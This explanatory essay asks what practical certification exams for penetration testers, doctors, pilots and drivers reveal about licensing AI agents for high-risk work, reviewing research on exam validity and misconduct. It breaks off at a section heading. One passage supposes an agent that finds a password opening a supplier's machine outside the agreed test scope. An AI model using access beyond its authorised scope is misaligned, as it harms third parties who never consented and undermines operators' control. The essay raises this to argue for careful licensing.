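# What practical certification exams teach about licensing AI agents for high-risk tasks

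## What do practical exams certify, and what would a licence for an AI agent be?

A practical exam is a test in which the candidate performs a piece of work, or a simulation of it, instead of answering questions about it. Doctors, pilots and drivers take such exams before they may treat patients, fly or drive unsupervised. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses, often take one too. AI companies now build software that does some of this work with little human help, and several bodies run or propose exams for it. How much a pass should count for software depends first on what passing shows about a person.

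### Certification, licence and accreditation

Certification is a statement by an examining body that a candidate met its standard. ISO's international standard for bodies that certify people defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills "to achieve intended results", and an examination as the part of the assessment that measures competence (ISO, 2026). The OSCP, an exam for penetration testers, leads to a certification that gives the holder no legal powers.

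A licence is legal permission to do a kind of work, and the authority that grants it can limit, suspend or withdraw it. Doctors in the United Kingdom need one to write prescriptions, sign death certificates or recommend compulsory psychiatric treatment, according to *Registration and licensing requirements*, published by their regulator, the General Medical Council. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines licences as credentials awarded by government agencies and certifications as credentials issued by non-governmental bodies, and only a licence conveys legal authority to work. In 2018, 21.8 percent of employed Americans held a licence, while 2.3 percent held a certification and no licence. Lacking a certification can still keep people out of a job. Of the workers with only a certification, 60 percent told the bureau that their job required it, whether the requirement came from their employer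 or the law.

Accreditation is recognition that an organisation meets a standard. The ISO definition, reprinted in *Accreditation* by the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. For example, in the *ECC Accreditation Certificate* (2024), the American accreditation board ANAB attests that the training company EC-Council meets the ISO requirements for certifying people. Since December 2023 the attestation has covered a practical hacking exam. It applies to how EC-Council runs its certifications, not to individual hackers.

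American aviation law uses the word "certificate" for a pilot's legal permission to fly, which is a licence in the terms above.

### Four practical exams

The company OffSec runs the OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) exam, which gives candidates 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines on a simulated private network while a proctor watches. Three of the machines are standalone. The other three form an Active Directory set, a small version of the Microsoft system that companies use to manage their users and computers. Candidates start that part with an ordinary user's name and password, as if a breach had already happened. They prove each break-in by retrieving a file from the machine, then have another 24 hours to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat the attacks step by step. OffSec grades the work, and the pass mark is 70 points out of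 100. Passing gives the holder a credential to show employers but no legal permission to break into systems, which still requires the consent of each system's owner.

An objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) tests doctors in a series of short encounters with simulated patients. The GMC uses one called PLAB 2 for doctors who qualified abroad. According to the GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*, it has 16 scenarios of eight minutes each and takes about three hours. In the GMC's *A sample OSCE station*, the candidate takes a telephone call from a role player as "James Horton", aged 45, who has a pain in his head. The candidate has to take a history, pick up on the patient's worries, identify a possible migraine and recommend what to do. An examiner marks the candidate's information gathering, clinical management and interpersonal skills. A pass allows the doctor to apply for registration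 with a licence, but does not itself grant one. According to the GMC's *What do you do after you get your results?*, a doctor who passed more than two years ago must also supply further evidence of knowledge and skills.

The American pilot's flight check has an oral part and a part in the air. *Flight Test Prep FAQ*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that a designated pilot examiner usually gives it. These examiners are private individuals authorised by the Federal Aviation Administration. Under the FAA's *General Aviation Airman Designee Handbook* (2015), they also issue the temporary certificate that lets a successful candidate start flying. The federal rule, online as the eCFR's *Practical tests*, requires the applicant to perform every task in the published standards, show mastery of the aircraft and demonstrate "sound judgment". An applicant who fails one area of operation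 fails the whole test.

In the British driving test, the candidate drives on public roads for around 40 minutes, following a sat nav or road signs instead of the examiner's directions for about 20 of those minutes. The government guide *What happens during the test* adds that the routes are secret and that a wrong turning is not a fault. A candidate can pass with up to 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious or dangerous one, as *Driving test faults and your result* explains. In June 2026, candidates failed 48 of every 100 tests in Great Britain, according to the government campaign Ready to Pass. Those who pass may immediately drive alone, including on motorways, which the test does not cover.

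The scoring rules matter as much as the tasks, because they determine what a pass rules out. In the driving test, one dangerous act fails a candidate who has otherwise driven well for forty minutes. OSCP points add up, so a candidate can pass with full marks on the Active Directory set and only low-level access to each of the three other machines. OffSec weights the exam at 33 percent for documenting findings, 26 for Active Directory, 18 for escalating privileges, 12 for identifying vulnerabilities and 11 for exploiting systems, which leaves nothing for avoiding damage. Candidates may also restore target machines up to 24 times, and can reset that limit once, so a candidate who crashes one loses little except time. OffSec withholds points for rule-breaking, but the rules concern forbidden tools and missing proof. The OSCP is therefore a demanding test of whether someone can break in, but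 it gives only weak evidence of whether they would do so carefully on a network that people were using.

### Agents, configurations and scope

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software and tools that let it take actions towards a goal. On its own, the model turns text into more text. In a penetration test, the software gives the model the results of a network scan, and the model produces a command. The software runs the command and passes the output back to the model, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. A penetration test is autonomous if the agent carries it out without a person approving each step.

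An examiner can only examine a particular configuration of an agent: the exact model version, instructions, tools, memory and permissions in place when someone tests or uses it. The model name alone is not specific enough. The same model might do little harm with a read-only scanner but a great deal with administrator passwords, and a developer can change the instructions without changing the product's name.

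Human exams already contain small versions of this problem. In the United States, an applicant may take the flight check with a copilot if the aircraft is approved for either one pilot or two. Because the examiner has only seen the applicant fly with a copilot, the certificate then carries the limitation "Second in Command Required" until the pilot passes alone. OffSec forbids AI chatbots in its OSCP exam because it treats them as help from a third party. In its newer AI red-teamer exam, which also lasts 24 hours, it expects candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably struggle. The same person could hold both credentials, and each would be evidence about a different combination of person and tools.

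The work also has a boundary, which penetration testers call the scope. It sets out which systems the owner has authorised the tester to touch and which actions the tester may take. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which binds the companies that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approves for such work, shows how detailed a scope can be. Company and customer agree on the system, the threats to test against and the types of test, and the final report lists the machines or address ranges that were in and out of scope. A customer can exclude a critical component for fear of an outage, and the testers then look for another way to assess it, such as comparing its patch numbers with known flaws. The testers describe their tools beforehand and discuss any additions before using them. They must not deliberately damage the system, must use "all reasonable endeavours" to minimise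 accidental damage, and may take no sensitive data off the network except what the report needs. One named team leader is responsible for everything the team does, and both the team and the customer must be able to reach that person throughout.

Suppose an agent running a real penetration test finds a password on a server it is allowed to test, and the password also opens a machine belonging to the customer's supplier. The agent ought to stop and ask, because the supplier hasn't agreed to be tested. In an exam network, a candidate earns points by moving on to the next machine, using the same commands the agent would use to enter the supplier's machine.

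A licence for such an agent would be permission from an authority to use a specified configuration for a defined kind of work, under conditions. The authority could suspend or withdraw it. The company or person operating the agent would have to hold the licence, since software cannot pay a fine or appear before a tribunal. The licence would determine whether the operator may offer this kind of testing at all. The operator would still need the customer's consent, and the scope would still determine what the agent may touch on a given job.

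Certification would also need some adjustment. The ISO standard for certifying people defines the candidate as a person and ability as a "person's capacity to perform a task". The 2026 edition added requirements for the use of AI in the certification process and allows AI to supervise an exam, but it does not provide for AI as a candidate. However, *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, repeats ISO wording that certification in general can concern "products, processes, systems or persons". An examining body could therefore certify an agent as a product, but it could no longer rely on the assumptions about people that make a short exam informative.

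### From a pass to safe conduct next year

A licensing authority mainly wants to know how a licence holder will behave on future jobs, but it must infer this from a few hours of exam performance. A candidate who does well in the exam probably has the general ability that the exam samples. Someone with that ability will probably perform well at work. Someone who performs well will probably work safely, and someone who works safely now will probably do so next year. Each of these inferences can fail while the others hold.

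OSCP results have not always reflected candidates' general ability. Before November 2024, candidates could reach the exam's Active Directory machines only by first exploiting a weakness unrelated to Active Directory. Those who missed it could not show what they knew about Active Directory, and OffSec acknowledged when it changed the format that it had no adequate way to assess them on 40 of the 100 points. An exam can also overstate a candidate's ability if they have practised the exam more than the job.

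Candidates who have the ability may also fail to use it at work. The OSCP network is a dedicated environment with no other users, whereas a customer's network is full of people trying to work. A medical candidate can be attentive for eight minutes in front of an examiner and brusque with patients on a Friday evening. In *PLAB Examiner top tips on how to avoid common errors*, the GMC tells candidates that examiners are judging how they would perform the tasks in real life, but examiners have to infer this from watching them with a role player.

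Good performance does not guarantee safe conduct either. A penetration tester who finds every weakness may crash a hospital's booking system in the process, or follow an interesting lead into systems outside the agreed scope, and greater skill makes going out of scope easier. Regulators also doubt that a pass remains good evidence of competence indefinitely. Every licensed doctor in the UK has to revalidate, according to the GMC's *Revalidation and the licence to practise*, and the security company Cobalt notes that the newer OSCP+ credential needs renewal every three years, although the plain OSCP never lapses.

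Small doubts about the four inferences behind a licence add up. If, for example, each inference held for 90% of the candidates for whom the previous one held, all four would hold for about 66 of every 100 candidates who passed.

Researchers who study exams measure their reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same candidate the same result when repeated. It falls when examiners mark differently, which is one reason to calibrate them. The GMC's *What commitment do we ask for?* schedules an hour each morning for PLAB 2 examiners to calibrate in pairs. Predictive validity is how closely test scores track later performance at work. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, where 0 means the scores don't help predict later performance and 1 means they predict it exactly. At a correlation of 0.5, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, only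 about two in three candidates in the top half of the exam will also be in the top half at work, compared with one in two by chance.

A test can be reliable and still predict performance poorly. Measuring candidates' height, for example, would give nearly the same figure every time but would barely predict how well they can hack. Good prediction still requires reliability, because a test whose results are mostly noise cannot correlate closely with anything else. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with later performance can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, so an exam with a reliability of 0.64 can have a correlation of at most 0.8.

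Even a modest correlation can be useful for human candidates, because the exam is only one of the checks on a professional's conduct. The exam also rests on an unstated assumption that the candidate is one person. Proctors and rules against outside help are meant to ensure that the person who passes is the person who later does the work, and nobody expects that person's mind to be replaced after the exam.

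A practical exam also relies on the candidate having a fairly stable character, which others check separately. Medical students answer questions about their fitness to practise when they apply for provisional registration, and the MDU, a doctors' defence organisation, warns them that events from before medical school can count. The NCSC requires everyone on a CHECK team to have security clearance, and team leaders also need a record of satisfactory work with customers.

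Human licence holders can also lose their careers. A doctor without a licence cannot practise, and a British driver returning from a ban may have to take an extended test of around 70 minutes. An operator's business can be at risk in the same way, but the AI agent it runs has no livelihood to lose.

Finally, a person can do only a limited number of jobs. A careless penetration tester works on one or two networks at a time, and a customer or team leader may notice the carelessness before it affects many others. But an operator could start a thousand copies of one agent configuration, all with the same flaw, on a thousand networks in one night.

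## Do practical exams predict how well people do the job?

Scores on practical exams predict later job performance, but only moderately. Psychologists who study hiring have measured the link for decades, mostly by comparing test scores with supervisors' ratings, and a good current estimate of the correlation is about 0.33. Researchers have studied licensing exams much less. For penetration testers, there seems to be little evidence beyond the opinions of employers and of the companies that sell the exams.

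### Work-sample tests in hiring

Hiring researchers call a practical exam a work-sample test. For about twenty years, they usually put its predictive validity at 0.54. That figure came from a 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter, who left no record of the studies they had used.

In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) reviewed the older literature again under stricter rules. Some earlier reviewers had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some of the original studies had compared only the top and bottom thirds of workers, which would raise a true correlation of 0.33 to about 0.39. In others, the person rating the work had also run the test or knew the scores. Six correlations with this last flaw averaged 0.69, so the choice of rater matters a great deal.

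In the studies that remained, the average correlation was 0.26. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, which makes any real relation between test scores and job performance look weaker than it is. The standard correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of about 0.6, this raises 0.26 to roughly 0.33. Researchers don't correct for noise in the test itself, because an employer or licensing authority has to use the actual score to make a decision.

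Roth and colleagues got nearly the same result whether they compared the tests with supervisors' ratings or objective measures of performance. They also found no clear trend with job complexity, which is mildly reassuring for work as complex as penetration testing. But only one of their correlations came from job applicants. The others came from people who already had the job, and they may approach a test differently from someone whose career depends on it.

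Other ways of choosing people do about as well. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published the summary of hiring methods that the field cited for two decades. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compare its figures with the revised ones they had published the year before. Because the correlation varies between settings, they also estimate the value it falls below in one setting out of ten, shown in the last column.

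| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | One setting in ten is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same planned questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. On these figures, such an interview predicts performance slightly better than watching the applicant do a work sample, but its accuracy varies more between settings. The middle 80 percent of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and from 0.21 to about 0.45 for work samples, so an employer who mainly wants to avoid a useless test might still choose the work sample.

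A faithful simulation may predict no better than this partly because it tests people at their best. Sackett and colleagues give the example of a US Army project in the 1980s, in which soldiers did jobs such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off the steps. Most people try hard for a short time when someone is watching, and psychologists call how well they do then their maximum performance. A practical exam measures something closer to this than to typical performance, which is the average over a long period and depends on effort as well as skill.

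### Range restriction

People who fail an exam usually don't get the job, so researchers can't compare their scores with their work. The remaining scores cover a narrower range, which makes the correlation between scores and job performance look weaker. If the correlation among all candidates is 0.33 and the top half pass, the correlation among those who passed would be only about 0.21. Researchers call this effect range restriction, and they can work back from 0.21 to 0.33 if they know how widely all the applicants' scores were spread.

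Researchers usually don't know how large the correction should be. Earlier reviewers took its size from the few studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. In those few studies, the employer had often used the test to choose people. But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the employer had hired in some other way. Scores among such employees should range nearly as widely as among applicants, unless the original hiring method was very similar to the test and the employer took only a small fraction of applicants. Sackett and colleagues therefore concluded that the old corrections were often much too large, and they made no correction where they had no sound basis for one.

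This argument explains much of the fall in the table, but probably not the fall for work samples. Hunter and Hunter corrected their 0.54 only for noise in the ratings, and Roth and colleagues did the same for their 0.33, so the lower figure comes from better data.

Some critics of the new approach argue that range restriction affects studies of existing employees about as much as studies of applicants, because the correlations in both are similar. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answer with figures from a 1984 review of mental ability tests. The correlation was 0.34 in studies of existing employees and 0.30 in studies of applicants whose employer ignored the score. It was 0.26 where the employer had used the score to hire, as expected if restriction is worst when employers select on the test itself. Sackett, Berry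 and colleagues also repeated an influential old calculation, which had put the spread of applicants' scores about 50 percent above that of employees. With newer data from about 38,000 people and an adjustment for mixing different jobs, the difference was 6 percent.

The argument has continued. Two of the three researchers behind the 2005 figure for work samples are among the critics in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"* (2025), by Bobko, Roth and colleagues. One of their main objections is to comparing methods when only one estimate is corrected for range restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* (2025) that most of the objections are unrelated to their rule about when to correct.

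The order of the methods in the table is therefore less certain than it looks. For practical exams, the uncertainty is mostly that 0.33 may be too low, because it includes no correction for range restriction. As an extreme case, if the employees in those studies had all scored in the top half of applicants on the same test, the correlation among all applicants would be about 0.50. The true correlation is probably much closer to 0.33, since most of them were hired some other way.

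This problem is most severe for licensing exams, because they decide who may practise. Someone who fails and gives up never produces a job record to compare with the score. *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues, 2025) combined 87 samples of people who had taken written tests of job knowledge. Tests that employers used for hiring or promotion had a validity of 0.47, but those used for professional certification had only 0.21. Part of the gap may arise because a certification exam has to suit everyone in an occupation. Tests of a whole occupation also had a validity of 0.21, compared with 0.36 for tests of one specific job. The OSCP likewise has to suit testers who will work on very different networks.

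### What a correlation of 0.33 means in practice

Suppose that half of the candidates pass, and that exam scores and job performance are jointly normal, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The probability that a candidate is above the median on both is then 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. Since half of the candidates pass, doubling this gives the share of passers who are above the median at work:

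1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.33, the arcsine is about 0.336 and the share is about 61 percent. If the exam had no connection with the job, the share would be 50 percent.

An exam result is weak evidence about any one candidate. If an authority used only that result to predict whether candidates would perform above or below the median at work, it would be wrong about 39 of every 100 who passed and 39 of every 100 who failed.

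The exam helps more when an organisation hires many people, because small advantages add up. If it hired 100 people who passed, about 61 would be good performers, compared with 50 if it hired at random. About 5 would rank in the bottom tenth of all candidates for job performance, instead of 10. Having fewer of the worst performers may be the better argument for a licensing exam, which is meant more to keep out poor practitioners than to find excellent ones.

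How well an exam filters candidates also depends heavily on how many pass. If only the top tenth passed, about 73 percent of them would perform above the median at work. If 95 percent passed, the figure would be 51 percent, barely more than the 50 percent expected without an exam.

### Practical and written exams for doctors

Some of the best evidence on licensing exams comes from medicine. In Canada, the same doctors took both a written and a practical exam, so the two can be compared directly. Part I of the Medical Council of Canada's qualifying examination tested knowledge and clinical decision-making on paper, and Part II tested clinical skills, including communication.

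*Doctor scores on national qualifying examinations predict quality of care* (Wenghofer, Klass and colleagues, 2009) studied 208 Ontario doctors whom the province's medical regulator had picked at random for a practice review. Other doctors went through their patient records, interviewed them and judged the care of 15 to be unacceptable. Doctors in the bottom quarter on the written exam had about 3.4 times the odds of being judged unacceptable, and those in the bottom quarter on the practical exam had about 4.2 times the odds (plausible range 1.3 to 13.6). Adding the practical score to the written score did not significantly improve the prediction (p = 0.07), but with only 15 bad outcomes, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

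*The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2009) covered many more doctors, 3,424 in all, who took the practical exam between 1993 and 1996. The Medical Council, which owned both the practical and written exams, paid for the research. For the doctors in Quebec, the researchers could use billing records to see how they treated their patients. The written exam had a reliability of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the practical exam and only 0.41 for the practical exam's communication score. These figures measure how consistently the parts of one exam rank the same candidates, which is easier to measure than the effect of taking the exam twice.

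Although the communication score was noisy, it predicted several outcomes that depend on what patients do after they leave the room. For every two standard deviations higher a doctor scored (roughly the distance from an average candidate to the top 2 or 3 percent), women aged 50 to 69 were 28 percent more likely to have a screening mammogram. Patients with badly controlled asthma were 12 percent more likely to use the preventive inhalers they needed. Patients who had stayed on a new blood pressure drug for two months were 20 percent less likely to stop taking it in the next four months.

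The written exam better predicted some medical decisions. The same gain in its clinical decision-making score was associated with 36 percent fewer emergency visits among the asthma patients, and no other score on either exam predicted those visits. Neither exam predicted whether doctors chose cost-effective drugs for high blood pressure. Antibiotics don't work against viral infections, yet higher overall scores on both exams were associated with more antibiotic prescriptions for these infections among male doctors, though fewer among female doctors.

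With so many scores and outcomes, a few of these associations probably arose by chance. But the communication score correlated only weakly with the written exam (0.14), and it predicted care that depends on talking to patients. The case for a practical exam is therefore strongest for skills that a written exam can't measure. The practical exam's total score, which mixes those skills with knowledge that the written exam measures more reliably, adds less.

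American studies mostly support licensing exams in general rather than practical exams specifically. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) linked doctors' scores to their patients' mortality, but the exam was Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, a written test, and the doctors had all trained abroad. A later study of more than 1,750 doctors and nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania tied higher scores to better outcomes for patients, according to *New Study* (2023), a summary from USMLE, the programme that runs the American licensing exams.

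The United States no longer has a national practical exam of this kind for most of its doctors. In Step 2 Clinical Skills, candidates travelled to one of a few test centres and examined a series of simulated patients. Its organisers suspended the exam in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in January 2021 they dropped their plan to relaunch an improved version. Critics had complained for years that it cost more than $1,000 before travel, when about 95 percent of graduates of American medical schools passed at the first attempt. With so few failing, the exam would have changed the quality of the workforce very little, even if scores had a correlation of 0.33 with outcomes. It may still have pushed medical schools to teach clinical skills, but that benefit would not show up in a correlation between scores and outcomes.

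### Taking the same test twice

If an exam result doesn't predict the result of a retake a week later, it can't predict performance a year later. *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*, by Baughan and Simpson, describes how researchers at Britain's Transport Research Laboratory checked this for the driving test at 20 test centres in late 1998. Learners who had already booked a test volunteered to take another within a few days. Neither they nor the second examiner knew the first result until both tests were over.

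Baughan and Sexton (2001) report in *Driving Tests* that 64 percent of the 366 learners got the same result both times. Another 20 percent failed and then passed, while 16 percent passed and then failed. The 64 percent is not much better than the roughly 52 percent that chance alone would have produced, given how many passed each test. Of the learners who passed the first test, 58 percent passed the second, compared with 33 percent of those who failed the first.

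The examiners were probably not to blame, because two examiners in the same car nearly always agree on the outcome. Baughan and Sexton think that many learners take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. In their simple model, serious faults occur at random around each learner's own average rate, and one serious fault means failure. A learner who averages one serious fault per test has a 37 percent chance of making none. The probability of getting the same result twice is then 0.37² + 0.63², or about 53 percent, which is barely better than a coin toss. It is 90 percent for a weak learner who averages three serious faults per test, and 83 percent for a good one who makes a serious fault in about one test out of ten.

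A longer test would help, and so would counting minor faults, which occur more often and so give the examiner more evidence. An American study, Jones's *The reliability of driver performance*, suggests that drivers' performance varies more than the measurement of it does. It found only modest agreement when novices repeated a driving test after two weeks, but very high agreement when drivers repeated it after half an hour. Learning during the two weeks might account for some of the difference.

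Retakes make the problem worse. In the British study, 37 percent of the learners passed the first test, but 58 percent passed at least one of the two. Another account of the study, also called *Driving tests*, explains that a pass in either was enough for a certificate. About a fifth of the learners therefore qualified on a second try a few days later, with hardly any time to improve. An examining body that allows unlimited attempts will eventually pass many borderline candidates, whatever its official standard.

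Baughan and Sexton still think the test works, mainly by making people practise until they have a reasonable chance of passing. Britain doesn't require a set number of lessons, and few people who fail give up for good. The test can have this effect as long as it reliably fails complete beginners, even if it sorts borderline candidates badly. A study of scores alone would miss this benefit, because it depends on how candidates respond to the exam.

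### Penetration testers

No public study appears to compare OSCP results with performance on real penetration tests. It is unclear whether anyone has made this comparison for the certificates of CREST and GIAC, two other bodies that examine security professionals.

Employers seem to value the OSCP. In *Why a 17-Year Veteran Pen Tester Took the OSCP* (2019), the security company Rapid7 reports that many people consider it one of the field's most respected certifications and that a growing share of security businesses require it of new hires. But an employer who hires only OSCP holders never finds out how other applicants would have done, so the employer's own experience is also subject to range restriction.

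OffSec makes stronger claims in *Beyond OSCP* (2026), a marketing guide for penetration testing firms. The company reports that after its training, newly hired consultants become productive sooner and teams get better at identifying threats. Even if these claims are right, they are about the training, not the exam. A firm that pays for months of instruction would expect better consultants even if the exam couldn't tell strong ones from weak ones.

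A proper study would be hard to run. Supervisors could rate their testers, as in other occupations, but they often can't tell how good a penetration test was. A tester who reports three weaknesses may have found them all or missed thirty others. Comparing testers' reports would also be difficult, because customers' networks differ in difficulty and few customers would let outsiders read the reports. Researchers could avoid these problems by having testers with known exam scores, including some who had failed, work on the same realistic network with a known set of weaknesses, but this would still measure performance on a simulated network rather than on the job.

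Until someone does this, other occupations offer the best guide. The OSCP resembles a work-sample test, which suggests a correlation with job performance of around 0.33. It is also a certification exam for a whole occupation, and written tests of that sort have a correlation of about 0.21. If the true figure is between the two and half of the candidates pass, then 57 to 61 percent of those who pass would be above the median at the job. This is a guess by analogy, and it concerns how well people do the work, not how much damage they might cause while doing it.

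## Do practical exams predict safe conduct?

Practical exams predict some kinds of misconduct but miss most of it. They mostly show how candidates perform at their best, whereas harm at work depends largely on what people do when they are tired or bored and nobody is checking. Most of the evidence is about doctors and drivers, because authorities keep records of complaints, disciplinary cases and crashes.

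### Maximum performance and everyday effort

In 1988, the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the typical and maximum speeds of supermarket cashiers. Scanners recorded their typical speed on ordinary shifts, and short timed tests measured how fast they could ring up a standard load of goods. The two speeds were only weakly related, so hiring the fastest cashiers in the test would have brought in many who were slow on an ordinary day. Across later studies of various jobs and tasks, the correlation between typical and maximum performance is about 0.42. If both follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 people in the top half under test conditions are also in the top half on ordinary days.

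In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson set out three conditions that produce maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused. Nearly everyone then tries hard, so the remaining differences in performance come mostly from ability. To check this, Klehe and Anderson had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up hardware prices on two retailers' websites, a task chosen because it was easy to learn but tiring. Eight other volunteers gave up. Under maximum conditions, the students tried harder, and their results depended less on how hard each one tried and more on knowledge and skill.

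Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They asked 167 business students to rate their classmates' teamwork, both in general and during a five-day period that called for maximum performance. Ability predicted both sets of ratings, but motivation predicted only the general ones. Mental ability may not even predict typical performance. In *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007), it was related to the maximum performance of 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees but not to their typical performance.

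None of these researchers measured safety, but extending their results to it seems reasonable because much of safe work consists of small, dull checks. For example, a penetration tester should reread the list of authorised addresses before launching a scan. The tester will probably do so with an examiner watching, but may rely on memory by the fortieth job of the year.

### Complaints against doctors

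*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, by Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), followed the same 3,424 Canadian doctors whose prescribing and screening Tamblyn and colleagues examined in 2009. It tracked them until 2005, which covered between 2 and 12 years of practice. Patients and others filed 1,116 complaints with the medical regulators of Ontario and Quebec, which upheld 696 after investigation. About one doctor in six had at least one upheld complaint. Most upheld complaints ended in a warning, and none led to immediate loss of a licence.

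The practical exam had 20 cases and produced separate scores for communication, gathering information from the patient, and solving the clinical problem. The table shows how much higher the rate of upheld complaints was for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower. Figures in brackets are small or uncertain enough to be due to chance.

| Score | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
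|---|---|---|
| Practical exam: communication | +38% | +38% |
| Practical exam: gathering information | (−2%) | (0%) |
| Practical exam: problem solving | (+2%) | (+1%) |
| Written exam: multiple choice | +25% | (+29%) |
| Written exam: clinical decisions | +51% | +77% |

Only the communication score in the practical exam predicted complaints, and it came from three or four of the 20 cases. Examiners gave low marks to doctors who were condescending or judgmental, or who ignored what the patient told them. More than half of the upheld complaints were about communication and attitude, so this part of the exam tested nearly the same behaviour that later led to complaints. The rest of the practical exam tested whether doctors could examine a patient and reach a diagnosis, and it did not predict complaints, even those about poor care.

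The best predictor was the set of clinical decision questions in the written exam, which concentrated on the points in a case where doctors tend to make harmful mistakes. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing cases for the practical exam in the same way. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for testing the points in a job where harmful mistakes are likely than for practical exams as such.

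Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had an upheld complaint about once every 23 years of practice, compared with once every 40 years in the top quarter. The bottom quarter received 236 of the 696 complaints, so about two thirds were against doctors who had scored better. After allowing for the written exam, Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that low communication scores accounted for an extra 9 percent of upheld complaints. The score was noisy, so a longer test of communication would probably predict complaints better.

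### What disciplined doctors were like as students

A student's record over several years reflects typical performance more closely than any exam does. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) used such records to compare 235 American doctors whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 who had no disciplinary record, matched by medical school and approximate graduation year. Researchers who didn't know which doctors had been disciplined searched the student files for criticism of behaviour, such as turning up unreliably at the clinic or arguing when corrected.

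Unprofessional behaviour appeared in the student files of 39 percent of the disciplined doctors and 19 percent of the others. After adjustment for grades, admission test scores and specialty, students with such a record had about three times the odds of later discipline. The link was strongest for severe irresponsibility, with about 8.5 times the odds. However, only 24 of the 704 doctors had been that irresponsible, and the plausible range is 1.8 to 40.

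Poor grades in the first two years and low admission test scores also predicted discipline, though less well. Scores on the first part of the national licensing exam, a written test, did not predict discipline once the model included the other factors, although many doctors' scores were missing. This makes sense because the boards were mostly punishing unprofessional behaviour. Papadakis and colleagues classed at least 74 percent of the 740 violations that way, including drug and alcohol use, fraud and negligence, and only 6 percent as incompetence or impairment.

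An unprofessional student record is still a poor basis for refusing someone a licence. About 61 percent of the disciplined doctors had no such record, and discipline is rare. Papadakis and colleagues cite a national rate of 0.3 percent of practising doctors, and at that rate only about 6 in every 1,000 doctors with such a record would be disciplined. The record might justify closer supervision, which does much less harm than refusal if the suspicion is wrong.

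### Driving tests and crashes

There seems to be little evidence that marks in a practical driving test predict later crashes. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) suggests a reason by distinguishing driving skill, the limit of what a driver can do with the car, from driving style, how the driver chooses to use it. Speeding, following too closely and talking on the phone are matters of style, and a learner can avoid all of them during a forty-minute test. Extra skill does not necessarily make people safer. One study from the 1970s found that licensed racing drivers had worse records on public roads than ordinary drivers.

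*Accident liability of novice drivers* (West and Hall, 1998), a study from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), followed 809 young learners through the driving test and for a year afterwards. Learners whose instructors rated them more skilled and more careful were more likely to pass. The full TRL report adds that some drivers may have adequate skill but a high risk of accidents for motivational reasons. It suggests that examiners might learn to recognise these drivers from how they drive on the test. This was a proposal for further research, and it would work only if such drivers drove on the test as they usually do.

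Britain had more success with a test of a different skill. Since November 2002, learners have had to pass a hazard perception test as part of the theory test. They watch films shot from a driver's seat and respond when they see a hazard developing. In one example, a cyclist comes round a bend towards a parked car, and then a second car appears behind the cyclist. That car will have to pull out to pass the cyclist just as the viewer's car pulls out to pass the parked one. Learners score well if they respond when the cyclist appears, but waiting until the cars are about to meet is too late.

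The evidence on the new test's effects comes from the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year study by Wells and colleagues (2008) that began with 42,851 learners. Helman and colleagues report that the test reduced first-year accidents by an estimated 17 percent, though the true figure could be as low as 3 percent. The estimate counts only accidents on public roads, above low speed, for which the driver accepted some blame. Drivers with the highest scores also had about 16 percent fewer of these accidents than those with the lowest. The study relied on surveys, and the department warns that the associations it found are not necessarily causal.

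Part of the benefit probably came from preparation. TRL researchers had argued for the test partly because learners can improve at hazard perception with training, and a compulsory test would make them train. A later trial of voluntary schemes for young drivers also suggests that training helps. According to TRL's *Driver2020 Summary of Findings*, learners who took up extra hazard perception training needed fewer attempts at the theory test and reported speeding less often in their first three months of driving alone. However, these learners chose to train, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

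The hazard perception test shows that an exam can predict safety when accidents happen because people fail to see danger coming. The test doesn't show how people will drive once they have seen the danger.

### Why the first months matter so much

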